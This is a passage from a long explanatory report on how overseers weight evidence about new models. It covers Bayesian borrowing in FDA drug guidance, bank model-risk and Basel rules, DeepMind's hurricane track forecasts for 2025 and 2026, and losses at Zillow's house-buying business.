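The starting weight of 80% is also a judgement. After 12 correct answers out of 20, a starting weight of 50% would give an estimate of 60%, and one of 95% would give 69%. The choice of fallback affects the estimate about as much. The uniform prior treats an accuracy of 10% as just as likely as any other, though hardly anyone would believe that a product on sale is right so rarely. If the overseer instead falls back on the group mean from the first example, 75% weighted as 20 cases, the estimate rises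 from 62% to 69%.

### When the local check is too small

If the local check covers only five cases and the system gets three right, the score is again 60%, but a system that is right 90% of the time could score that low by chance on so few cases. So the weight on the vendor's record falls only from 80% to 67%, and the estimate is 78%.

Luck can also hide the conflict. A system with a true local accuracy of 60% would get at least four of five local cases right about a third of the time. The mixture would then put its accuracy at 87% or more, and the local check would seem to have confirmed the vendor's claim. With 20 local cases, such a system would get 15 or more right about 13% of the time, and that score would keep the vendor's weight at 80% or above.

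Before collecting any data, an overseer can assume that the system is much worse locally than the vendor reports and calculate how often the planned check would still produce a reassuring estimate. If that would happen too often, the overseer should make the check larger. If a larger check is impossible, the starting weight will largely determine the result, and the overseer should defend that weight as a judgement rather than claim that the local data support it.

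### What the FDA asks of drug companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks companies for simulations of this kind when they borrow evidence for a drug trial. Its draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) gives advice on borrowing. The draft covers drug trials, not AI systems, but the problem of relevance is the same.

The FDA warns that adult results used at full weight would often meet the usual standard of proof by themselves and would overwhelm the children's results, whatever those showed. It suggests a prior centred on a benefit similar to the one seen in adults, but with more uncertainty. Companies borrowed adult data in supporting analyses of the drugs empagliflozin and linagliptin for children with type 2 diabetes. The FDA's reviewers recognised that the disease progresses differently in children, but judged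 the underlying biology similar enough to justify borrowing.

The draft covers both fixed discounts, such as the power prior, and discounts that depend on how well the old and new results agree. The FDA notes that the latter protect better when the results conflict but leave more settings to justify, such as how quickly borrowing should decline as the results diverge. It interprets the starting weight in a mixture prior as the probability that the outside source applies. People who know the field can discuss that probability more easily than a power of 0.2.

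The FDA sets no value for either number. The company running the trial proposes one and has to justify it to the agency in advance. The grounds include how similar the patients are, whether both studies measured the same outcome in the same way, how recent the old data are and whether other treatment has changed since. The company may also formally consult a panel of experts. If it has reliable evidence of how large a difference between the populations is, it can correct for it directly instead of only discounting the old data. For example, the design of a proposed trial in children with multiple sclerosis used a model of how relapse rates vary with age to make the adult data more relevant.

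Much of the FDA's advice aims to stop companies from choosing convenient evidence. It tells them to set the rules for including sources before searching for them, to report which sources they left out and why, and to consider evidence that suggests the drug does not work. The FDA adds that settling the borrowing method before anyone knows the results of the trials to be borrowed can be an advantage. An overseer should likewise settle the value of *a* and the choice of comparison group before seeing the scores.

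The company also has to show how much the borrowed data influenced the result. One measure is the prior's effective sample size, which is 20 patients in the example with an a of 0.2. The final report should also repeat the analysis with stronger and weaker borrowing. In the screening example, this would show that the decision changes at an a of 0.41. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) interprets the FDA's central message as an expectation that companies explicitly justify their priors and success criteria, not just permission to use Bayesian methods.

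The American Academy of Pediatrics supported the agency's draft but asked for clarifications, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation. The academy stressed that data on childhood conditions tend to be limited, and it wanted companies to justify the use of adult studies case by case. Its concern fits the arithmetic above, since small trials in children are least able to reveal that the adult results don't apply.

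### The FDA's draft on AI models

The FDA takes a different approach when the evidence in a drug application comes from an AI model. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), also a draft, sets out seven steps for establishing a model's "credibility". Here the word means justified trust in the model's performance, not the factor Z. A company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. It then rates the risk of relying on the model, plans how to test it, runs the tests, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

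The risk rating combines how much the decision depends on the model with how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants an AI model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The risk is high because nothing else informs the decision and a mistake could kill someone. In another example, an AI system uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume would be serious too, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the FDA rates the risk as medium.

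A high-risk model has to meet stricter performance criteria, and the FDA may ask for more detail about it. The company should test the model on data not used to develop it, for instance from a different trial or health system, and report confidence intervals for every performance measure. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.

If the tests fall short, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, collect more data, put controls around the model's use, change the modelling approach or give up that use. Like a lower Z, the first option reduces the model's influence on the decision, but the FDA doesn't require anyone to calculate the reduction. Two companies with the same model and the same thin record could add different amounts of other evidence and both satisfy the reviewers.

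The FDA published both documents as drafts for comment, and even its final guidance only recommends an approach, so a company may use a different one if it meets the law. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that turnover among senior officials had left the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. Federal agencies have since replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under an executive order, so readers looking for the current version will find the FDA's AI documents listed under the new name (FDA, 2026).

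### How bank supervisors treat new models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much money they could lose, and a model for a new product may have almost no record. For fifteen years the main American advice on this was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

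The Federal Reserve and OCC said banks could allow for a model's uncertainty by making its inputs or output more pessimistic, placing less emphasis on the output, or using the model only alongside others. If a bank had too little data to validate a model before use, it was supposed to document the gap, tell users and senior managers, and compensate with other controls. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until it had fixed them.

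They also told banks to record every time staff overrode a model and to check how the overrides turned out. An overseer can use such a record to test whether they are discounting a model by the right amount. The model needs revision if overrides consistently improve on it, while staff are probably discounting it too much if overrides make the results worse.

In April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the new guidance, banks should still generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need prevents that, they should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell those affected, and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The same principles apply to vendors' models, even when the vendor keeps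 the code and data secret. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loans, but a bank that asks a language model for advice on the same loans has to rely on its own general risk controls. For now, American banks have the least specific advice on the systems with the shortest records. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

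### Rules that set a number

The FDA and the American bank regulators leave the size of the discount to judgement. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for how much capital banks must hold, does the same in some of its rules and fixes the size in others.

A bank that uses its own model to estimate how often borrowers will default has to add a margin of conservatism. The margin must be larger where weaker data and methods make larger errors likely, but the committee gives no general formula. One simple choice is to add one standard error. If 10 of 1,000 past borrowers defaulted, the estimate would rise from 1% to 1.3%. With 100 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, it would rise only to 1.1%. Like Z, the margin reflects how thin the record is, but it always raises the estimated default rate, whereas shrinkage would lower the estimate if the default rate on comparable loans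 were 0.8%.

For losses on trading, the committee sets the size of the discount itself. The bank's model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, and the bank counts the days it exceeded that loss over 250 trading days. Under the 1996 rules, a bank with four or fewer such days multiplied the model's estimate of risk by 3 to set its capital. The multiplier was 3.4 for five days and rose to 4 for ten or more. The committee's later standard keeps the same bands but uses multipliers from 1.5 to 2.

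A bank can't argue its way to a lower multiplier on this scale, and anyone can check the calculation. But 250 days is a thin record for an event that should happen on 1% of them. A perfectly accurate model has an 11% chance each year of having five or more bad days and incurring a penalty. If losses exceed a model's estimate twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of avoiding a penalty. The scale also uses only the bank's own recent record, not the records of similar models, so it has the same weakness as the square-root rule in insurance.

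### Whether a safety margin biases the estimate

The main objection to a margin of conservatism is that it makes estimates wrong on purpose. If a bank overstates the risk of default, it may turn away people who would have repaid. Margins also compound. A bank calculates its expected loss by multiplying the chance of default by the amount outstanding and the share it would fail to recover. If three teams each add 20% to a different one of these numbers to be safe, the expected loss rises by 73%, which none of them intended.

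The Federal Reserve and OCC themselves warned in 2011 that the effect of a pessimistic adjustment in a complex model may not be obvious, and that an assumption that is cautious today may not stay cautious. Picking an extreme value from a model's own range of outcomes gives little protection if that range is wrong. A bank may also treat the safety margin as a reason not to improve the model. If the margin is excessive, people who use the model may start to discount its output, and then nobody knows how much caution remains.

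A pessimistic accuracy figure may not be cautious for an AI system that raises alerts, as with the newborn screening test. With an a of 0.5, an alert implies an 18% chance of the condition. An overseer who took another five points off the accuracy to be safe would get 14% and ignore every alert.

Defenders of the margin can reply that holding too little capital is the worse error, because the bank can fail and harm its depositors and other banks, whereas holding too much loses it some business. The estimate may also be biased. A bank whose model shows less risk can hold less capital, so it has a reason to prefer optimistic models, and a margin offsets some of that optimism. A margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates also rewards the bank for collecting more.

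These are good reasons for extra protection, but only the point about optimism is a reason to change the estimate. A bank that knows its estimates run low can measure the shortfall and correct it. The unequal consequences of errors should affect the decision, as Winkler and colleagues argued about medical tests. The 2011 guidance already let a bank keep this protection separate from its estimates by holding extra capital against errors in its models. The equivalent for an AI system is to report the best estimate of its accuracy and separately require a second opinion, a cap on the number of cases or a lower threshold for following up. The overseer can then relax the safeguard as the local record grows, without working out how much caution earlier staff built into the estimate.

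## Hurricane forecasts from a new AI model

Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, while a bank may wait years to learn whether its model judged a loan correctly. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the paths and wind speeds of Atlantic and eastern Pacific storms, and it publishes its errors every year. In 2025 its forecasters began using an AI model from Google DeepMind that had almost no live record. That season the model predicted storm paths more accurately than the official forecast at most lead times, so the results give a rare measurement of how much accuracy is lost by discounting a new system too much.

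Google launched the model in June 2025, after tests in which it placed cyclones 140 km closer to their actual paths than the leading European model did, according to CIOTechOutlook. In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024) had already tested four earlier AI models on the storms of 2023, which none of the models had trained on. The models predicted storm tracks about as well as the best conventional models, which solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, but their forecasts of wind strength were worse than a simple guess from past storms. These results gave Hurricane Center forecasters good reason to give a new AI model some weight on track and hardly any on strength.

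### How the Hurricane Center makes a forecast

Every six hours, forecasters predict a storm's position and highest sustained wind at eight lead times, from 12 hours to five days. They start from the output of many models, but most global models finish too late to be used directly. The noon run of the main American model is ready at about four o'clock, an hour after the official forecast goes out. Forecasters take the previous run instead and shift it to match the storm's current position. The official comparisons test DeepMind's model in this adjusted form, so it had no advantage from fresher data.

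The Hurricane Center also compares each forecast with a no-skill baseline called CLIPER5. This simple statistical model uses climatology, meaning how past storms behaved, and persistence, meaning how the storm is moving now. It has no information about the surrounding weather. Skill is the share of the baseline's error that a forecast removes:

skill = (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

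In the Atlantic in 2025, the baseline missed a storm's position two days ahead by 191 nautical miles on average and the official forecast missed by 53, so its skill was 72%. (A nautical mile is 1.85 km.)

The baseline helps to separate good forecasting from easy storms. In *Forecast Verification Report*, the Hurricane Center's official review of 2025, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that the Center's three-day track errors in the eastern Pacific were 32% below their five-year average. But the baseline's errors were 12% below average too, so the storms were easier than usual. For wind strength in the Atlantic, the official five-day errors were 50% above average, while the baseline's were 90% above, so the forecasters had become more skilful in a very hard season. An overseer who looks only at an AI system's raw score can overrate the system after easy cases or underrate it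 after hard ones.

Forecasters rely most on consensus models, which combine the forecasts of several other models. One of these, TVCA, is a simple average. Another, the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), tries to correct each model's biases and weights each model by its performance on a set of earlier forecasts. A model without such forecasts can't get a weight this way.

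Forecasters can add to a new model's thin record by running it on past storms. This takes little computing time with AI models. An early one produced a ten-day global forecast in about a minute on a mid-range server. However, the storms must not have been in the model's training data, so a recently trained model may have only a season or two of storms to be tested on.

### The official results for 2025

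The Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, for a season with 13 named storms. The table gives the average track errors in nautical miles for forecasts where both DeepMind and the official forecast were available:

| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
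| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind as slightly ahead in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours. Three days ahead, its average error was 18% smaller, though the lead looks small when measured as skill (77% against 72%). In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind led the official forecast and every consensus model from 48 to 120 hours. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the Pacific, because the model wasn't yet available.

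In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast is better than any individual model. The table shows that this was not true of Atlantic track forecasts in 2025. It was true over 2023–25 as a whole, but DeepMind has no full record for that period. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that DeepMind also beat the official forecast of storm strength at most lead times in 2025. In the official figures, it did so at three of eight lead times in the Atlantic and at none in the eastern Pacific.

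### Counting storms instead of forecasts

The 240 forecasts provide far fewer than 240 independent cases, because two forecasts issued six hours apart concern the same storm in nearly the same weather. If a model's forecast of the high-pressure area steering the storm is wrong, the same error will probably recur in forecasts issued over the next day or two, and they will all miss in the same direction.

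The formula behind the earlier example of four clinics gives the record's effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The Atlantic comparison at 72 hours covers 103 forecasts from at most 11 storms, or about nine per storm. If the correlation between forecasts for the same storm is 0.5, the 103 forecasts are worth about 20 independent ones, and if it is 0.8, they are worth 13. Issuing forecasts more often would barely help, because with a correlation of 0.5, eleven storms can never be worth more than 22 independent forecasts.

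DeMaria and colleagues make a milder correction by treating forecasts less than 18 hours apart as related, which reduces the 103 to roughly a third. But a whole storm can be hard or easy for a particular model. Local 10 reports that Hurricane Melissa alone raised the main American model's average Atlantic track errors for 2025 by roughly 20% to 30% at lead times of four to seven days. Because one storm can shift a season's average that much, the number of storms is a better measure of the record's size. Even that number may overstate it, since storms in the same season often meet similar weather patterns.

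DeepMind's lead at 72 hours in the Atlantic was 15 nautical miles, and how much anyone could conclude from it depends on the number of independent cases. Suppose the difference between the two forecasts' errors had a standard deviation of 50 miles across cases. With 103 independent cases, the standard error of the lead would be about 5 miles, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. With 20, it would be 11 miles, and a lead of 15 could easily be luck. The eastern Pacific results are more valuable than another hundred forecasts of the same Atlantic storms would have been, because they come from different storms.

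### A second season

*The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) reports that, by 6 September 2026, DeepMind's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, and covered the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together. Pooling the two regions in the 2025 table gives a five-day lead of 6%, so DeepMind might seem to have improved a lot.

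Most of that change probably comes from where the storms were. *A Bittersweet Summary of the Exceptionally Quiet 2026 Hurricane Season* (McNoldy, 2026) describes most of the year's ten Atlantic storms as brief and weak. The longest-lived, Fay, was a named storm for five days, and it came after Franklin's cut-off date. The Atlantic can therefore have supplied hardly any five-day forecasts by early September, and the 30% is essentially a Pacific figure. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, DeepMind's five-day lead was already 22%. The 2026 figures are better read as a similar result on new storms, which still matters because it makes luck a much less likely explanation for the first season's results.

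The model's most public success was with Hurricane Isaias, which came ashore at Destin, Florida, on 9 October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reported that conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The main European and American physics-based systems were at least a day late.

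Isaias, the Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026, provides little more than one case for judging the model, and journalists chose it because the result was striking. Hogsett warns against judging a new tool by one storm and notes that conventional models did better on some other storms in 2025. The Pacific record is more informative because the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms in 2026 (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*).

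In mid-October, DeepMind was still ahead of the official track forecast across all storms in both oceans, according to Franklin's preliminary figures. The Hurricane Center probably won't publish official figures for the full season until spring 2027, since its last two annual reviews came out in April 2025 and March 2026.

### Good on track, useless on strength

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs the leading physics-based global model, also has an AI model. Local 10 reports that in 2025 the AI model had smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its forecasts of storm strength showed no skill. An overseer who gave the model a single weight for overall quality would have trusted its track forecasts too little and its strength forecasts far too much.

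Such models underpredict a hurricane's strongest winds because of how developers trained them. Training rewarded small average errors across a grid of points, and the strongest winds occupy a tiny area. If a model predicts strong winds 15 km from where they occur, the scoring penalises it both for winds that weren't there and for winds it missed, so it scores better by predicting a broader, weaker storm. DeMaria and colleagues checked this by shifting an idealised storm 15 km every six simulated hours and each time finding the storm that best fitted the shifted one. Its winds weakened and spread out, much as in the AI forecasts, though more slowly. The historical weather data used in training also understated the strongest winds.

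DeepMind avoided much of the earlier AI models' weakness in forecasting hurricane strength by including recorded strengths in its new model's training data. Forecasters who had judged the new model by the earlier ones would have been roughly right about its track forecasts but too pessimistic about its strength forecasts. Knowing how the new model differed from the earlier ones would have helped them more than a better estimate of the earlier models' average performance.

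The European AI model's wind forecasts for 2025 were almost 29 knots too low on average, according to Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. If forecasters had averaged its forecasts equally with those of four unbiased models, the result would have been about 6 knots too low. Giving the model less weight would reduce that error but also lose any information in its forecasts about which storms would strengthen.

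Maier-Gerber and colleagues instead trained a second AI system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict the first one's errors. On storms from 2025, which were not in its training data, the correction reduced the average bias to about 2 knots and cut the typical error by two-thirds, to 11 knots. Adding 29 knots to every forecast would have helped less, because the first model's error was around 70 knots for storms that strengthened rapidly, so the correction had to predict when the shortfall would be large.

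HCCA already weights models separately for track and strength. *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach* reports that the European physics-based model contributed most to its track forecasts, while two specialised hurricane models were the most important for strength. Separate weights make sense because a model can forecast track well and strength badly. In the official 2025 results for the Atlantic, the European model had a five-day track error within 2 nautical miles of DeepMind's, but its two-day wind forecasts were worse than the no-skill baseline.

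A model's relative accuracy also varies by lead time and by ocean, as the 2025 table shows. Using a separate weight for each combination of two outputs, eight lead times and two oceans would require 32 weights per model. Dividing the record this way would leave fewer past cases for estimating each weight.

### When equal weights do better

Economists noticed long ago that a simple average of several forecasts often beats a combination with carefully estimated weights. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. The usual explanation, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), is that the best weights often improve only a little on equal ones, so errors in estimating them can easily make the combined forecast less accurate than a simple average.

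Suppose forecasters combine two models whose typical errors, a and b, are 50 and 60 nautical miles. Neither model is biased, and their errors have a correlation r of 0.5. The best weight for the first model is:

weight = (b² − r × a × b) / (a² + b² − 2 × r × a × b)

= (3,600 − 1,500) / (2,500 + 3,600 − 3,000) ≈ 0.68

With that weight, the combination has a typical error of 46.7 miles. With equal weights it is 47.7, so knowing the best weight exactly would gain just one mile. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the weight from past errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, estimating it from n independent cases multiplies the expected squared error by (n − 1) / (n − 2):

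| How forecasters set the weight | Weight on the better model | Typical error (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 10 cases | usually 0.38 to 0.97 | 49.5 |
| Estimated from 25 cases | usually 0.50 to 0.85 | 47.7 |
| Estimated from 100 cases | usually 0.59 to 0.76 | 46.9 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 47.7 |
| Best weight, known exactly | 0.68 | 46.7 |

Estimated weights need about 25 cases to perform as well as equal ones. If one Atlantic season's 103 three-day forecasts are worth only 20 independent ones, the simple average is still slightly better. The error from estimating weights grows with the number of models. With 25 cases, it adds 4% to the squared error for two models and 26% for six. Forecasters can also shrink the estimated weights towards equal ones.

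HCCA's results fit this explanation. It beat the simple average, TVCA, at every lead time in the Atlantic in 2025, with a three-day error of 87 nautical miles against 99. But over 2023–25, TVCA was slightly better at the longer lead times, where there are fewer past forecasts to learn from. HCCA's track forecasts seem to improve with a longer training set, while its strength forecasts depend less on the set's length. *An evaluation of the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach* (Simon and Penny, 2017) found that HCCA did well on season averages, but its performance relative to the simple average could change from one forecast to the next.

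Estimated weights can do clearly better with a longer record. *The Hurricane Track Fit Consensus Model for Improving Hurricane Forecasting* (2022) used eight Atlantic seasons to fit separate weights and bias corrections for each forecast hour. In cross-validation, which tests a method on data held out from the fitting, the model's errors were about 8% smaller than the official forecast's at 24 and 72 hours.

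Part of such a gain can come from correcting biases that all the models share, which no average can remove. *TaiJi* (2026) combined five models that all moved cyclones too slowly, so their simple average was 42 km behind the storm after two days. A learned correction halved that lag and had smaller track errors than the simple average from 24 hours onwards, though there were too few cases beyond 72 hours to be sure.

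Some statisticians think the puzzle arises as much from method as from short records. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that the usual tests often can't detect a real advantage for estimated weights, and that more efficient ways of estimating them can avoid the problem. This supports improving the estimates where there is enough data, but it doesn't help with a model in its first season. Even a long record becomes less useful when a developer changes the model, as Google did when it updated DeepMind's storm tracker in September 2025.

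### What the discount cost

The official forecast blends models and judgement. If a blend with fixed weights has a larger squared error than one of its components, that component's weight was too low, at least in hindsight. The Atlantic figures at 72 hours allow a rough guess at the weight forecasters gave DeepMind. The average error was 87 nautical miles for HCCA, 67 for DeepMind and 81 for the official forecast. If the official forecast had been a blend of just HCCA and DeepMind, and their errors had a correlation between 0.5 and 0.8, DeepMind's weight would have been between 12% and 19%. The best blend would have given DeepMind a weight of at least 76%.

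These numbers are only rough, because forecasters don't use a fixed weight and the calculation treats average errors as standard deviations. Still, 12% to 19% is about the weight DeepMind's model would have had as one of five to eight models in a simple average. That would have been a sensible weight in June 2025. The model had no live record, and some AI forecasts did not reach forecasters reliably on time. The National Hurricane Center (2025) reported that the previous season's official track forecasts had set accuracy records at every lead time and beaten every model at four and five days.

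The difference in accuracy can also be expressed as warning time. In 2025, DeepMind's three-day Atlantic forecasts were about as accurate as official forecasts made nine hours closer to the event. For four-day forecasts in the eastern Pacific, the gain was about 20 hours, close to the extra day of warning that Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) claims the model can give. At five days in the Atlantic, there was no gain over the official forecast. Hurricane warnings go out about 36 hours ahead, and at that lead time the average error of the official Atlantic forecast was 7 nautical miles larger than DeepMind's. For a city deciding whether to evacuate, the longer lead times may matter more.

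Forecasters give three reasons for not simply following the model. One is that its track can jump back and forth with each six-hourly update, and officials can't order and cancel an evacuation each time. Michael Brennan, the Hurricane Center's director, told Meszaros that continuity is one of the main things human forecasters provide. Their best example is Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official ones shifted steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

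Consistency is a good reason to smooth the model's forecasts, but the Hurricane Center could do that by averaging DeepMind's last few forecasts instead of giving more weight to less accurate models. If the jumps between forecasts are mostly noise, averaging would also make them more accurate. If the jumps reflect new information about the storm, averaging would delay that information, and the Hurricane Center would have to decide whether the steadiness is worth the delay. Local 10 notes that the Hurricane Center knowingly trades some accuracy for consistency, which may explain part of the gap in the table.

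Their second reason is that the model is weaker at forecasting storm strength. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, its wind errors were larger than the official forecast's at every lead time, and 27% larger at 60 hours. By September 2026 it was only about as accurate as the official forecast, and HCCA was more accurate than both. According to Brennan, the Hurricane Center's blended forecast predicted Isaias's strength better than the model did. These results justify giving less weight to the model's wind forecasts, but not to its track forecasts.

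The third reason is that nobody can explain the model's errors. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right", Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, told Meszaros, and the wrong forecasts are just as unexplained. If forecasters don't understand why a model fails, they may not recognise a storm it is about to get wrong. DeMaria and colleagues found three forecasts, out of more than 1,200, in which an early AI model produced winds of over 500 knots. Any forecaster would have thrown those out, but a plausible but wrong track would be much harder to spot.

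Physics-based models give forecasters more to reason about, but they still made large errors. In 2025, the main American model's five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm positions were off by an average of 362 nautical miles, more than twice DeepMind's error, and its forecasts had Melissa turning away from Jamaica too soon. A model that forecasters understand deserves extra weight only to the extent that their understanding helps them catch its mistakes in time. The Hurricane Center could use its own archive to test whether it does, much as American regulators told banks to check their staff's overrides.

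It could use a similar method to measure how much accuracy is lost by keeping forecasts consistent. For each forecast, staff would record the position they thought most likely before smoothing it to fit the previous forecast. At the end of the season, they would compare the errors of these positions with those of the official forecasts. Any lead DeepMind's model still had over the unsmoothed positions would show how much accuracy forecasters had lost by giving the model too little weight.

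## Zillow's house buying and the selection of favourable estimates

Zillow, which runs a popular American property website, bought thousands of houses with the help of a valuation model before it closed its house-buying business in November 2021. A company that buys houses this way acts on only some of the model's estimates. It picks the deals that look profitable, and the owners then decide which offers to accept. Both choices favour houses that the model has overvalued, so a model can be right on average and still overvalue the houses the company buys. The Hurricane Center can't select among a model's estimates in this way, because it has to forecast every storm.

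### From a website estimate to a cash offer

Since 2006 Zillow has published the Zestimate, a model's estimate of a home's current value. In 2018 it began making cash offers to homeowners through a new business, Zillow Offers. The company planned to make light repairs to the houses and resell them for a small profit.

Staff could change an offer at several points. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) summarises the process described by investors who sued the company. A pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, and other models then estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. According to KTVZ, Zillow also evaluated the house in person and calculated repair costs before making a final offer. In February 2021 Zillow began making initial offers in some markets without a pricing expert, citing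 "the confidence we have in the Zestimate" in a press release.

The investors allege that Zillow later fell behind its targets, and that between about June and August 2021 staff added an average of 4% to 8% to the prices its algorithm and analysts had suggested. Inman (2021), citing anonymous accounts given to Business Insider, reported that employees called the drive to buy more houses Project Ketchup because Zillow wanted to catch up with its rival Opendoor. Purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.

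In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It stopped making new offers in mid-October, and two weeks later it was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to large investors for $2.8 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021), an average of $400,000 each. On 2 November it announced that it would close its house-buying business and lay off a quarter of its staff.

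Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million that quarter and expected to lose up to $265 million more. *Form 10-K*, Zillow Group's annual report for 2021, gives a lower final figure of $407.9 million in write-downs for the year. The Real Deal (2022) reported an average loss of about $25,000 per house before interest, or roughly 6% of a typical price.

### What the published error rates left out

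The same annual report gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for homes that were not. On a $400,000 house, those errors are about $11,000 and $29,000. If the errors followed a normal distribution, their standard deviations would be about 4% and 11%.

The lower figure depends partly on information that a buyer making an early offer wouldn't have. In Inman's *What's The Deal With Zillow Changing Its Zestimates?* (2018), a Californian appraiser described a house listed at $380,000 with a Zestimate of $380,414. When a buyer agreed to pay $335,000, the Zestimate quickly dropped to $346,364. The appraiser suspected that list prices influenced the model, and Zillow told Inman that this was at least partly right. The owner or agent who sets a list price has usually seen the house, so the estimate benefits from their judgement, much as Epic's first sepsis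 model benefited from doctors' suspicions.

The higher figure is closer to Zillow's position as a buyer, but it measures error in estimates of a house's current value, and Zillow needed to predict the price it would get after months of repairs and marketing. A median error also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. A model that is 7% too high on half of all houses and 7% too low on the other half has a median error of 7% and no bias, but a company that buys only the houses it overvalues will overpay every time.

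The company's own trading record was also an unreliable check, because house prices were rising. Zillow aimed for a result within 2% of breaking even on each house. In the second quarter of 2021 it made almost 6%, and its chief operating officer said that much of this came from rising house prices. If the market rises by 5% while a company owns a house, paying 5% too much for it doesn't show up as a loss.

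### Documented causes and inferred ones

Zillow's filings show that it bought houses for more than it later expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company also said the business would need too much capital and make its earnings too volatile. Slow renovations also contributed, since they left Zillow holding unsold houses for longer. The investors allege that Zillow caused this backlog itself by giving contractors less work and paying them lower rates.

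The market slowdown can't easily explain all of Zillow's loss. Zillow Offers lost $421 million before tax in the third quarter, according to Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*. RealTrends puts the same quarter's losses for two competitors at $56.8 million for Opendoor and $15.3 million for Offerpad. The companies differed in size and in how they reported losses, but they faced the same national slowdown.

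The alleged increases in offers could explain much of the difference. On a $400,000 house, an increase of 4% to 8% is $16,000 to $32,000, about the same as Zillow's average loss. If the investors are right, managers' increases to the model's prices may have done as much damage as the model's errors. But the investors also say Zillow had been underestimating how fast prices were rising, so some of the increase may have corrected an error.

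No trial has tested these claims. Zillow Group maintained in its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) that it had improved its pricing models, but not enough to make the business viable. The Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in October 2026, and three weeks later Zillow agreed to pay the investors $212.5 million. The settlement needs court approval, according to Bishop's *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit over failed home-flipping* (2026).

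The claim that sellers and buyers selected the overvalued houses is an inference. Fortune (2021) reported that Bank of America found, in one sample, that Zillow had first listed houses at about 5% above what it paid, then often cut the asking price by about 6%. Overpaying for any reason would produce that pattern. None of the public accounts compares the offers that owners accepted with those they refused, which would be necessary to measure the effect of selection. Still, the selection effect follows from simple arithmetic, and any buyer in Zillow's position would have had to allow for it.

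### Sellers who know more than the model

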